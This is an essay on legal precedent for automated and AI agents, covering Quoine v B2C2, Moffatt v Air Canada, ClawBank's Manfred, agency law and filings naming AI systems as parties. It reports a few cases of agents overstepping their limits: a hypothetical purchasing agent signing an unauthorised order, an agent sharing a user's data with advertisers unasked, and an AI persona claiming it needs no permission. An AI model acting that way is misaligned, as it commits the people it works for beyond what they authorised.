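The fifth judge, Lord Mance, would have let Quoine cancel. He agreed that the customers had made no mistake about a term, so the trades were not void at common law. But he thought that in equity the court should ask what a reasonable trader would have concluded if he had known about the trades and the state of the market. Any such trader would have seen a fundamental error, and Boonen's email showed that he had seen one too as soon as he looked.

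Lord Mance thought the majority's rule left out the circumstances that matter most in an ordinary mistake case. If a seller quotes a price per pound when he means per piece, a buyer who knows the market will notice. Under the majority's rule, a court instead asks what a programmer believed months earlier, before the market situation arose. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote, and people who use them do not accept every result of a malfunction. He also thought it unconscionable for B2C2 to keep what it had recognised as a windfall, even though the company had done nothing wrong to get it.

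The judges disagreed about whether firms that trade by algorithm have accepted the risk of absurd results. The majority thought the firms had, since they could have written a cancellation right into their contracts. Lord Mance replied that people could always avoid needing the law of mistake by drafting better contracts, and that courts help them anyway.

His test would work less well if the price were less extreme. Everyone can see that 250 times the market rate is an error, but at three times the rate, on a small exchange for a volatile currency, reasonable traders would disagree. An exchange with the power to cancel would then be tempted to use it whenever an important customer complained, and Pulsar had in fact pressed Quoine hard to cancel. The test does have one practical advantage in that it doesn't depend on how the software works.

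### Software that does not follow fixed rules

That advantage matters because B2C2's program was not AI in the current sense. It could not develop its own responses to new conditions, and both courts relied on this. Thorley expected the law to develop further, especially for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". He declined to comment on the legal relationship between computers and the people who program them, although Quoine had urged him to treat the programs as legal agents.

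An AI purchasing agent built on a language model can give different answers to the same request. Suppose that a supplier's website offers the furniture company 40,000 brackets for $60 instead of $60,000, and the company's agent accepts. The engineers who trained the model never considered bracket prices, the employee who wrote the agent's instructions only told it to find good prices, and the manager was asleep when it placed the order. But the agent's log contains a line noting that the price is probably a typing error. Under the majority's rule, it is unclear whether anyone "knew" about the error. The supplier wins if the log counts as the company's knowledge, but the company wins if only people can know things. Under Lord Mance's test, the supplier clearly wins, because any reasonable buyer would see the error.

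*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) reports Yeo's (2020) view that the ruling depends on the program being deterministic. For an AI system that learns its behaviour, Yeo suggested adapting the rules of agency, with the programmer as principal and the AI as agent. That would raise the question of what the AI had authority to do, which the programmer rule avoids. It would also still focus on the programmer, who may know very little about what a learning system will do for a particular customer. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* considers the same problem for systems that run with no human in the loop. *Algorithmic Contracts*, a Singapore Law Review article evaluating the appeal ruling, points out that contract law presupposes an agreement between two human beings.

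The question was still open in late 2026. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites the Singapore ruling for cases where one party's system acts on terms generated by the other party's system. It says the law on contracts formed between AI agents is unsettled and depends on which country's law governs the contract. The majority of judges in the Singapore case had suggested that legislation might eventually suit algorithmic trading better, though they saw no need for it in 2020.

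Outside Singapore, the ruling is persuasive authority, and the standing of its judges gives it some weight. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020), a note from a set of London barristers, points out that the majority included Singapore's Chief Justice and a former Chief Justice of Australia. However, the rule would not carry over in full to England or Australia. English courts doubt that equity can set aside a contract for unilateral mistake at all, while Australian courts treat such relief mainly as a matter of equity. An English judge who adopted the programmer rule might be able to apply only its stricter, common law half.

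### C$812 for a wrong answer

The Canadian case involved much less money. On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. A chatbot on the site said that the airline offered reduced bereavement fares and that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. But its reply linked to a page stating that the bereavement policy did not apply once travel was complete.

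Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for a total of C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduction on 17 November. Air Canada refused. In February 2023, one of its representatives admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada also offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims quickly and informally. The tribunal held no oral hearing. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented Air Canada. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers decided the case in a nine-page ruling, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

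Rivers treated the case as a claim for negligent misrepresentation. For the claim to succeed, Air Canada had to owe Moffatt a duty of care, its statement had to be untrue or misleading, and it had to have made the statement negligently. Moffatt also had to have relied on the statement reasonably and lost money as a result. Rivers found all five elements, and he saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

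In the decision's famous paragraph, Rivers addressed Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The airline had not explained why. Rivers wrote that it was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called a remarkable submission. He reasoned that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website.

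The phrase about a separate legal entity is Rivers's own summary of the airline's argument, and the decision does not quote the airline as using it. Rivers did not need to consider whether an AI system could ever be a legal person, and he cited no authority on the point. The airline's other defence, based on its contract terms, failed because it did not file the terms. Rivers therefore did not decide whether terms that clearly excluded chatbot errors would protect a company that did file them.

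He awarded C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, or C$812.02 in total.

### How a small claim became an authority

The decision binds only Air Canada and Moffatt. The tribunal's members are free to depart from it. In a dispute over a shared building, one member of the Civil Resolution Tribunal described its earlier decisions as "not binding" but persuasive, and in another case a member followed an earlier decision while noting that he did not have to. The British Columbia Supreme Court can review the tribunal's decisions. Courts in Toronto, London or California have no duty to follow the Moffatt decision.

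News of the decision spread very quickly anyway. The tribunal put it online on Wednesday 14 February 2024, as CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information* reported. By Thursday, Thompson (2024), in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, had summarised it for clients of the law firm Dentons. On Friday, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a note by the Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman, called it both a milestone and an incremental development of the law. The Washington Post had reported the story by Sunday. On Monday, Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to an email list for legal scholars, remarked that another list was already "going full tilt" at the case. He thought it was a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, but expected many similar disputes.

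Several details changed as the story travelled:

- The tribunal turned into a court. Khan (2024), in *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability regarding misinformation*, named the tribunal correctly in the first sentence, under a headline that did not. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) likewise attributes the ruling to "a Canadian court".
- The chatbot became an AI system that had made up a policy. Manatt's *AI Gone Wild*, a note from an American law firm, has "fabricated" in its title. But Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was, and McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, from a Canadian firm, points out that it may not have used AI at all. An employee could have typed the wrong answer into a script.
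- Rivers's summary hardened into the airline's own argument. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) quotes the words about a separate legal entity without his "in effect". *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) goes further and puts in quotation marks a sentence that does not appear in the decision. It also describes the case as "a significant legal precedent".
- Damages for a careless statement became a duty to keep a promise. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* reports that the airline was legally bound to provide the refund, and contrasts this with a car dealership that did not have to honour its chatbot's offer.

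The last change matters most for later cases. If a chatbot's promise is binding, the customer gets what it promised. If the claim is for negligent misrepresentation, the customer gets compensation for relying on a false statement. A shopper offered a new car for one dollar by a dealership's chatbot would get the car under the first rule, and perhaps compensation for the taxi fare to the dealership under the second. In Moffatt's case, the two rules gave nearly the same amount, because Rivers measured the loss as the difference between the full fare and the bereavement fare. This helps explain why people who read that the airline had to pay the discount took the promise to be binding.

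More careful writers reached much the same conclusion. Business Law Today, an American publication, conceded that the chatbot ruling was "admittedly" not a court decision, but still drew the general lesson that companies remain liable for the actions of their AI tools. Out-Law News, published by a British law firm, reported the case to readers in another legal system. By 2026 the case was being used for planning, and *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) uses it as a model loss to examine which insurance policies might cover a chatbot's mistake.

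None of these writers was a judge deciding a case, and their agreement does not turn the decision into law, but it does affect what companies expect. A lawyer who advises a client that the company is responsible for its chatbot's errors can now illustrate the advice with a case the client has probably heard of. The case makes a good example because the decision is short and free to read, the claimant is sympathetic, and the airline's argument sounds absurd in one sentence. After the first few weeks it was also familiar, and someone who needs an example of chatbot liability will pick the one that readers already know, much as the people Schelling questioned picked Grand Central Station.

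The Singapore ruling had none of these advantages, although it has far more legal authority than the Canadian decision. The trial judgment alone runs to 126 pages, according to Daley (2019), a lawyer who thought it was possibly the first common law judgment on entirely automated trading of this kind. The case is also much harder to retell, because one has to explain margin loans.

### New law or old law

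The judges in Singapore described their task as applying existing law with incremental adjustments, which is mostly accurate. Contracts made by unattended machines were not new, even apart from statutes on electronic agents. The majority relied on a 1971 English case about a car park's ticket machine and a 2007 one about software that issued insurance policies. But Thorley had found no authority on whose knowledge counts when programs trade with each other, or at what time that knowledge is assessed. The rule about programmers filled that gap, so the case changed the law on that point, at least for deterministic software in Singapore.

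It is harder to find anything new in *Moffatt*. Rivers took the test for negligent misrepresentation from a 1993 decision of the Supreme Court of Canada and applied it to a website. Sookman saw a development because earlier law had dealt with pre-programmed tools, but nobody proved that Air Canada's chatbot was anything else. If it worked from a script, the case did not extend the law. California has since barred defendants by statute from pleading that an AI system acted autonomously, but a legislature could have done that without knowing about *Moffatt*.

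The main effect of *Moffatt* was probably to draw attention to a rule that most lawyers would have predicted. That can still change behaviour, since many managers who buy chatbots have never asked a lawyer about them. But citations are poor evidence of such a change, and the only correction on record came before the decision. Air Canada said it had noted the chatbot's error for an update a full year earlier. In September 2017, long before either ruling, Quoine also added a clause allowing it to reverse abnormal trades, and it had already been considering one.

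### What a reviewer could have seen

Thorley listed seven safeguards that would probably have saved Quoine, and a reviewer could have identified any of them before the trades. They included a clause allowing it to reverse abnormal trades, which other exchanges already had, and an alert for the failed program. The platform also had no circuit breaker to stop trading when the order book was empty, and never checked whether customers owned the bitcoin it was spending for them. These ordinary engineering and drafting checks didn't require anyone to think about precedent.

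By the morning of 20 April, the trades had happened and Quoine had to decide what to do about them. A reviewer would have seen the word "irreversible" in the terms of use. She would also have known that B2C2 stood to lose some 3,000 bitcoin and was likely to object. A lawyer could have told her that no court had decided whether the law of mistake covered trades between two programs, so a lawsuit could easily make new law. B2C2 had just asked Quoine to call. Quoine could have asked it to give up the trades before cancelling them, though B2C2 might have refused.

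Air Canada had a similar choice. Its chatbot made a simple error that anyone could have found by clicking the link in the answer. A reversibility check would probably have recorded nothing, since the chatbot changed no files and moved no money. As *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) puts it, the chatbot only spoke. If the airline had refunded Moffatt in early 2023, few people would have heard about the error. Instead it offered a coupon, then fought a C$880 claim before a tribunal that publishes its decisions, using an argument it did not explain.

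In both cases, the precedent came from how people responded to the software's mistake. A precedent review of the agent's original act would have missed this unless it also covered what the company would do if the act went wrong. From such a review, Air Canada could have learned that it would probably lose and that the decision would be public. It could hardly have foreseen that lawyers on three continents would be quoting the decision within a week, but newspapers were always likely to cover an airline that blamed its own chatbot for misleading a bereaved customer.

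## The first company and the first contract attributed to AI agents

On 1 May 2026, ClawBank, a small American project that sells financial services for AI agents, announced that its agent Manfred had formed a company in Ohio and obtained a US tax number and a bank account. Seven weeks later, ClawBank and a partner, Shodai, announced that two agents had negotiated and signed a contract for a logo. The companies described both events as firsts. American law had already recognised contracts made by software for about 25 years, so neither event needed new law. The events may still have changed what banks, suppliers and the public expect of AI agents, but most of the evidence comes from companies that want those expectations to change.

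### Where a person had to appear

JBizNews reported that ClawBank said Manfred had formed the company without any direct instruction, and cited an Ohio registration for Aineko LLC. In the same announcement, ClawBank said other agents could now form companies through it. Justice Conder, the developer behind the project, was a little more cautious, saying in a statement that "to the company's knowledge" no AI agent had done this before (Griffin, 2026, *ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account*).

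Public records can confirm only a small part of the story. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Articles of organization* (2021), the public filing for an LLC, or limited liability company, gives notice of little more than its name and its statutory agent, who accepts legal papers on its behalf. An entry for Aineko LLC would show that the company exists, but not who owns it, who typed the form, or whether the idea came from the software. The tax application and the bank's file are not public.

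The rules for each step are more informative, because they show where a person had to be involved.

| Step | What Manfred reportedly did | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio company | Filed for Aineko LLC | One or more "persons" execute the articles, and the statutory agent signs an acceptance |
| US tax number | Completed the online form and got a number within seconds | The form names a human who controls the company, with that person's own taxpayer number |
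| Bank account | Opened an insured account in the company's name | The bank identifies the humans who own or control the company |

The first row leaves some room, since a "person" in company law can be another company, but the second leaves almost none. *Responsible parties and nominees*, guidance from the US tax agency (the IRS), requires the responsible party on an application to be a person who controls the business and its money, which rules out a stand-in with little control. Companies could once use their own tax numbers to obtain more, but the IRS (2019) ended that as part of a security review.

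*Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a blog post from the blockchain infrastructure company BlockEden.xyz, concludes that either the form named Conder or another human, in which case Manfred was not the controller on record, or the form was inaccurate. ClawBank said that ownership and tax rules still applied "where required", which does not settle which is true.

Other accounts of the human role conflict. BlockEden.xyz also wrote that no human signed the founding documents, while Claw Times reported that a human has to co-sign the initial filing. Rentier Digital's *An AI Just Got a Bank Account*, a personal blog post, says that Conder signed as the company's legal guarantor but offers no document to support this. The order of events is also unclear, because JBizNews reported that Manfred's manifesto mentioned a bank account in April, before the Ohio registration.

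Most likely, a person supplied an identity and the software did the paperwork. A competing service works this way. In Meow's *Form Your LLC in Claude*, a founder describes forming a Delaware company through an AI agent. The founder chose the type of company, the state and the name, then verified their identity on a phone with a social security number, a driving licence and a selfie. The agent did the rest without further prompts. This saves a founder some work, but it is a much less significant first than a company with no human behind it.

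### "I am the precedent"

The best-known line about the company, "I do not need permission to exist. I am the precedent," comes from an X account in Manfred's name. It ends a post, quoted in da Costa's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet*, that lists a tax number, a bank account, a wallet and a manifesto. The account uses the name of Manfred Macx, the hero of Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, and a photograph of Max Headroom, a fictional television presenter from 1985. None of the writers who quote the line explains how they know that software composed it. Conder could have written it himself, or told the software what sort of character to play.

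Taken literally, both sentences are wrong. An Ohio LLC comes into existence when the secretary of state files its articles, so Aineko LLC did need the state to act. No court had ruled on anything, so there was no legal precedent. But precedents also form outside the courts, and a boast can help create one. Based only on routine paperwork and a social media post, the summary above da Costa's article said that "legal precedent" now enabled AI agents to compete independently in markets.

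### A contract for a logo

The June contract involved two agents, each with its own Ohio company. According to the companies' account, reported by the cryptocurrency news site Unchained, the agents negotiated the scope, price, deadlines and acceptance terms, then signed through an ordinary e-signature service. The agreement was a Ricardian contract, a type that Ian Grigg introduced in 1996 to tie legal prose to machine-readable data. *ClawBank and Shodai Ship the First Ricardian Contract Signed Between Agents* explains that the signed document contains the address of a blockchain program. One side submits the logo to the program, which pays automatically when the work is accepted.

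Conder said that the deal was not a scripted demonstration, and that he gave the agents "one goal: find another legal entity, and buy or sell something." So a human decided that there would be a contract, but if his account is accurate, the agents chose its subject and had real discretion over its terms. However, ClawBank supplied the agents on both sides, so no independent supplier had to decide whether to trust an AI agent's signature. Other suppliers would have learned much more from such a decision.

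The endorsements were not independent either. Joe Lubin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, praised the arrangement in the announcement. He had invested in Shodai the previous November, in a $2.5 million funding round led by his company Consensys.

### Other firsts

In 2023, the British company Luminance demonstrated two AI systems negotiating a contract with each other. OODA Loop, summarising a CNBC story, called it "a world first" and said no human was involved. Luminance's chief of staff said the process ran from opening the contract in Word, through the negotiation, to sending it to the e-signature service DocuSign. This was a first for negotiation by language models, but the 2026 contract could still be a first because the agents also signed it, each had a company, and a program handled the payment.

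Anthropic had also run an experiment called Project Deal, in which AI agents traded on behalf of 69 employees. BlockEden.xyz, writing before the logo contract, reported 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total. Programs had made contracts with each other with no human watching much earlier. The software in the Singapore cryptocurrency case did so in 2017, and businesses were exchanging orders between computers in the 1990s.

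Companies have a similar history. In 2021, Wyoming passed a law that let blockchain organisations with automated voting rules register as LLCs. Two years later, a US regulator won a default judgment that treated one such organisation, Ooki DAO, as a "person" it could take action against. Manfred's company was new mainly because a language model filled in the forms.

Each of these claims can be true as worded. A later reader who remembers only "the first AI contract" will not know which claim was meant, and may conclude that nobody had worked out the law.

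### Laws that already covered electronic agents

The E-SIGN Act, a federal law from 2000, covers contracts made by "electronic agents", meaning automated systems that act without a person reviewing the action at the time. A court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound." Attribution means treating what a machine did as the act of a person or company, and the Act does not specify how to do this.

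Under the Act, an electronic signature needs a "person" who adopts it with the intent to sign, and the U.S. Code definition of a person includes limited liability companies but not software. The parties to the logo contract were therefore the two Ohio companies, which signed through their agents.

This also answers supporters of the logo contract who asked whether upgrading the AI model halfway through a contract would change the counterparty. It would not, for the same reason that a company stays bound when it replaces its purchasing manager.

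State law goes further. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* reports that every state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a 1999 model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Under Ohio's version, which Trellis reproduces, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. UETA attributes an electronic signature to a person if it was that person's act, and any kind of evidence, such as a login or security procedure, can prove that it was. Its official commentary treats an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it.

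Attribution is harder when the tool goes beyond anything its user chose. TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, quotes the UETA commentary: "the requisite intention flows from the programing and use of the machine." That works for a program that reorders stock when the shelf is low, since someone chose the threshold. But TinyFish also describes an experiment in which researchers asked an agent to subscribe to a creator on a mock website. The agent agreed to share the user's data with advertisers because it concluded that this was required, though the user had never considered the data. UETA's drafters had foreseen software that could act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left the courts to decide how to treat it.

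The newest of these texts is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on international trade law, adopted in 2024. A model law is a template that binds nobody until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL's *Draft guide to enactment of the Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) explains that the Model Law covers both systems that follow fixed rules and systems whose output is unpredictable. It avoids the words "autonomous" and "decision", in case they suggest that software has a will of its own. The Model Law attributes an action to whoever uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another method. A party cannot rely on an action if it knew or should have known that the other party could not reasonably have expected that action.

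So the logo contract was legally unremarkable. Cases are harder when a company's agent signs something the company did not want, and the company's response can then matter more than the signature.

### How one honoured contract can affect the next

In the invented bracket example, the manager cancelled the agent's $60,000 order on Tuesday. Suppose she had decided instead that the price was good. Agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others, would then apply in stages:

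1. On Monday, the agent had no permission to sign. The company was not bound unless it had already given the supplier reason to think otherwise.
2. On Tuesday, the manager read the terms and told the supplier to go ahead. This is ratification, and it binds the company as if she had approved the order beforehand. She has to accept the whole contract, so she cannot keep the price and reject the delivery date.
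3. Three months later, the supplier delivers and the company pays. The supplier has now seen the company honour an order that only the agent signed.
4. The agent then orders another 40,000 brackets, and this time the manager refuses. Ratifying the first order did not authorise the second. But the supplier can claim apparent authority, because it reasonably believed that the agent could sign and the company's own conduct led it to believe so.
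5. After several such orders, the supplier can also point to a course of dealing, meaning a sequence of past transactions that shows how the parties understand each other. If the standard terms require the buyer's "approval", a court might accept the agent's signature as approval because both sides have been treating it that way.

A single honoured order will not usually get the supplier to the fifth stage, which requires a sequence of transactions. It can support apparent authority, but only for similar transactions. A supplier that has seen the agent buy $60,000 of brackets has some reason to trust another order of that size, but very little reason to trust a $2 million factory lease. Another supplier that has never heard of the first order cannot have relied on it.

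The company can also honour the contract without setting a precedent. The manager could email the supplier that she is accepting this order as an exception and that future orders need her signature. The supplier would then find it hard to claim that it reasonably believed the agent could sign alone. The email takes a minute to write, but she may not think to send it while everyone is pleased with the price.

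### If the agent is only a tool

All of this assumes that an AI agent can be an agent in the legal sense. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, note that the technical idea of an agent only partly matches the legal one. The law professor Deborah DeMott, who was responsible for the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law, thinks the shared word is misleading. Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, reviews DeMott's article *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* and quotes her description of agentic AI as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". Legal agency is a relationship between two persons. The agent consents to act for the principal, owes it loyalty, and can be liable for losses, which requires assets. A purchasing program, however complicated, does none of these things.

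If DeMott is right, the company used a tool to send the bracket order, much as it might use a fax machine, so the order was probably the company's own act from the first day. The internal rule about sign-off does not help the company unless the supplier knew about it or had reason to. The supplier relies on what the company appeared to say, and courts generally hold people to that. TinyFish reports that the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin take a similarly strict view and argue that a company that uses an AI system to make contracts cannot avoid responsibility by saying it didn't know what the system did.

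Honouring the first order matters less on the tool view, because the company was probably bound anyway. It still matters if the supplier knew about the sign-off rule, because each unsigned order the company pays for gives the supplier more reason to think the rule has lapsed.

DeMott would keep some of agency law. She suggests that the doctrine of apparent authority could still make a company liable when it presents a tool to outsiders as having authority. Mik, who also criticised the trial ruling in the Singapore case, objects that if the system is a tool, its user is already liable and the doctrine adds nothing. Mik also objects that the doctrine requires the outsider to see two parties, an agent and a principal, while a customer who deals with Amazon's shopping bot would probably think of it as Amazon. The Canadian tribunal similarly treated Air Canada's chatbot as part of the airline's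 website.

Mik's second objection is convincing for a chat window on a company's website, but weaker when a company gives its agent a name, a biography and a social media account, as ClawBank did with Manfred. A supplier who receives an order from "Manfred" may well wonder who Manfred works for and what Manfred is allowed to sign. The way a company presents its agent can affect which legal argument is available later.

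Agency law generally treats a principal as knowing what its agent knows, if the information matters to the agent's work. If AI systems were legal agents, a company might be presumed to know everything its AI system had read or could have inferred. DeMott thinks this could simplify lawsuits, but Mik doubts that courts can treat information in a neural network like knowledge in a person's head.

### Honour, repudiate or stay silent

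Because of these disagreements, the manager can't be sure on Tuesday which view a court would take. Honouring the contract is the safest choice for the current order, but it also creates the strongest expectation about the next one, unless she states the limit in writing.

Prompt repudiation means telling the supplier that the agent had no authority and that the company does not consider itself bound. On the agency view, this may be enough to end the matter. On the tool view, it may be a breach of contract, and the company could owe damages, particularly if the supplier has already bought steel. Either way, the supplier now knows the limit on the agent's authority and would struggle to deny that later. But the company must be consistent, because suppliers and judges will soon stop believing it if it disowns its agent's bad bargains and keeps the good ones.

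The manager's original phone call was less clear than this, because people normally ask to be released from a contract only when they think they have one.

Silence is tempting because it has no immediate downside, and it is the response the company is most likely to give by accident, since nobody may have read the contract. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in the United States, a business that receives a written confirmation of an order has ten days to object in writing. If it misses the deadline, it can no longer use the lack of a signed document as a defence, although the supplier still has to prove that they had an agreement. UETA counts an electronic message as received even if no individual is aware of it, so a confirmation that reaches only the agent's inbox may start the ten days. If the manager knows what happened and lets the supplier start work, a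 court may treat her silence as consent.

A reversibility check shows little of this, because all three responses could leave the same entries in both companies' books on the day after the order. The responses differ in what the manager said and when she said it.

### What happened afterwards

It is harder to tell whether Manfred changed anyone's expectations. It received considerable publicity, some of which overstated the case. Claw Times wrote that the company "belongs to the agent itself", which the public filing could not show. A blog post on Rentier Digital recalls that Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said in March that AI agents could not open bank accounts because they would fail identity checks. The post presents Manfred's account, 53 days later, as a way past that obstacle. If a human passed the check for Manfred, Armstrong was still right, but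 readers who missed that detail may now expect banks to accept agents as customers.

None of this shows that a bank or supplier changed its practices. Some services that might look like consequences came first. Meow, for example, was already offering bank accounts for agents in April. BlockEden.xyz predicted in May that the number of agent-formed companies might grow from one to a thousand within a year, but it sells services to blockchain developers and has an interest in that growth.

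The clearest institutional development came from Delaware, where many American companies are registered. *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes a plan for an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, whose daily business an AI agent would manage. John Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the project, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, so they are advocating a plan they sponsor.

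An AIC would be able to own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Its single member, a person or another company, would have to keep it adequately funded. The member would be liable for the AIC's debts only after failing to fund it, or using it for fraud or a wilful violation of the law. Each AIC would have to keep a log of its activities and tell its counterparties that it is a test entity, that the state does not endorse it, and when the test will end. Officials could suspend an AIC or ask a court to dissolve it.

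The proposal appeared ten weeks after ClawBank's announcement, and BlockEden.xyz had predicted in May that states would compete to write such rules. But Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez do not mention Manfred, and they trace the idea to a 2023 essay in *Science*, co-written by Nay, about companies that software might run without a human in charge. Manfred may have made the proposal seem more urgent, though there is no direct evidence of this. Rentier Digital reports that Ohio, by contrast, is working on a law to prohibit AI systems from holding legal personhood.

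The Delaware plan handles expectations more carefully than ClawBank did. A supplier to an AIC would learn at the start what it is dealing with and whom to complain to, and would not have to infer the agent's powers from a previous order. The programme would expire after 30 months, but its sponsors want it to leave a full record that legislators can use to write permanent rules.

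## AI systems named as plaintiff, inventor and author

Some first instances are filings in which someone writes an AI system's name on an official form meant for humans and waits to see what the court or office does. Since 2018, people have named AI systems as the inventor of a food container, the author of a picture and, reportedly, the plaintiff in a claim for unpaid work. Most of these filings failed, but the refusals are now the leading authority in several countries on whether an AI system can be an inventor or an author.

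### A claim for $100

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in late January 2026. People create an agent, usually give it a personality, and direct it to join. Within days, an account called PolymarketHistory announced that a Moltbook agent had sued a human in North Carolina. The announcement, quoted in the blog post *Welcome to Moltbook*, listed unpaid labour, emotional distress and a hostile work environment, and put the damages at $100.

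It is unclear how much of this happened. The Express Tribune's *Moltbook Mirror* put "filed a lawsuit" in quotation marks and described only a legal threat that an agent had posted online. *Moltbook*, from the legal technology news site Artificial Lawyer, mentioned "what appeared to be a lawsuit". None of these accounts gives a docket number or names the court or the defendant.

Even a genuine court filing would not establish who was behind it. Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, reported that Gal Nagli of the security company Wiz had gained access that let him pose as any agent on Moltbook. Nagli said there was no way to verify whether an agent or a person had written a post. The established facts are that somebody announced a lawsuit, several publications repeated the announcement, and more than a thousand people bet on whether such a suit would happen.

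### Betting on a filing

Traders on Polymarket, a prediction market, bet on whether a Moltbook agent would sue a human in a US court by 28 February 2026. A "Yes" share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so its price in cents is roughly the percentage chance that traders give the event.

Struct, a site that lists trades on such markets, reproduces the terms. A human could file the suit for the agent if the papers clearly named the agent as plaintiff, but a human merely using a bot's name did not count. The court did not have to recognise the agent as a person, and a filing counted "regardless of outcome", even if the court later dismissed it because the agent had no legal capacity to sue.

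The terms therefore did not require the case to succeed, so a trader who was certain that a judwould dismiss it could still pay 99 cents for a Yes share. Yellow's *Can an AI Agent Actually Sue You?* reported that the odds rose from 19% to 45% in less than a day. They stood at 64% when *Welcome to Moltbook* quoted the announcement. The last Yes trades on Struct's list were at 99.9 cents, so traders clearly expected a payout by then. This is some evidence of a filing, but it is weaker than a court record because the terms also accepted "a consensus of credible reporting".

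The market also gave people a reason to file. As Yellow noted, traders saw that any suit could trigger a payout, whatever its merit. At 19 cents a share, 1,000 shares would cost $190 and pay $1,000 once someone filed. The profit would be $810, minus a court fee that is often around $100 for a small claim. Nothing shows that a trader did this. But expectations usually follow a first instance, and here people were betting on a filing before it happened, with bets that could have paid for it.

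### Capacity to sue

Artificial Lawyer called the suit a stunt because an agent on its own has no legal personhood and is not a company. Lawyers would say it lacks capacity to sue, meaning the legal ability to be a party to a case. Humans have this ability, although a child needs an adult to act on their behalf. Companies have it because legislatures gave it to them, but no American legislature has given it to software.

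Capacity is different from standing, which requires that the plaintiff has suffered an injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. The Moltbook agent would have had trouble showing capacity, and also standing, since it had no wages to lose. A judge could briefly dismiss its claim for lack of capacity alone, without considering whether it had been overworked. That dismissal would apply a settled rule and add almost nothing to the law.

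In March 2026, Seth Brunell asked the Vermont Superior Court for an emergency order to stop OpenAI from altering its language model. He said that he had found four entities in the software, named Alara, Lyra, Kael and Ember, that the changes would harm or destroy them, and that he was their guardian. In *Seth Brunell v. Open AI Opco, LLC* (2026), Judge Daniel Richardson refused the order because Brunell had no legal relationship with the entities, he was not a lawyer, and a litigant generally cannot raise someone else's rights.

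Richardson did not decide whether the entities existed. Instead, he listed what Brunell had taken for granted:

- that the entities were autonomous and had free will
- that they had rights which outweighed OpenAI's right to control its own software
- that they were capable of appointing Brunell to represent them
- that Brunell had a legal right to bring their claims

The order binds no other court, and Richardson offered a further hearing once Brunell had formally served OpenAI. But a lawyer planning a similar claim can use the list to work out what to prove, and opposing counsel can copy it into a motion to dismiss.

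### Human litigants with AI help

Lawsuits that a person brings with an AI system's help are much more common. *A Man and His Muse AI Agent Sue Meta* (Koebler, 2026) describes how Joe Thomas, who owns a countertop business in South Carolina, sued Meta in November. Thomas had given an agent called Baby Mia, which runs on Meta's Muse system, access to his Facebook pages. Meta then disabled the accounts, apparently because its filters misidentified the agent as a hacker. Thomas said that the agent "filed the whole lawsuit herself".

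Thomas's business lost at least $25,000 worth of work, and he has capacity to sue no matter who typed the complaint. The headline, however, makes the agent sound like a second plaintiff. The agent had also contacted Senator Tim Scott's office, whose privacy form listed "Baby Mia — AI assistant to Joe Thomas" as someone to keep informed. This less formal first may matter more than the lawsuit. No law required the listing and no court is likely to review it, but it will become the office's practice if staff do the same for the next constituent because they did it for Thomas. Meta restored the accounts soon after Scott's office stepped in, and Thomas is still seeking $75,000.

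Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI also began with a human litigant. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim against the insurer in January 2024, on terms that barred her from reopening it. *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) recounts that after her lawyer told her this, she uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being "gaslighted". ChatGPT said she was. She fired her lawyers and, with ChatGPT's help, produced 21 motions, eight notices and statements, and a subpoena.

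In March 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) sued OpenAI, not ChatGPT, for interfering with a settlement and practising law without a licence, among other claims. Pierga thinks this is one of the first cases to accuse an AI company directly of unlicensed practice. If the insurer wins on that claim, a court will have held a company responsible for software that did a lawyer's work, without needing to treat the software as a person.

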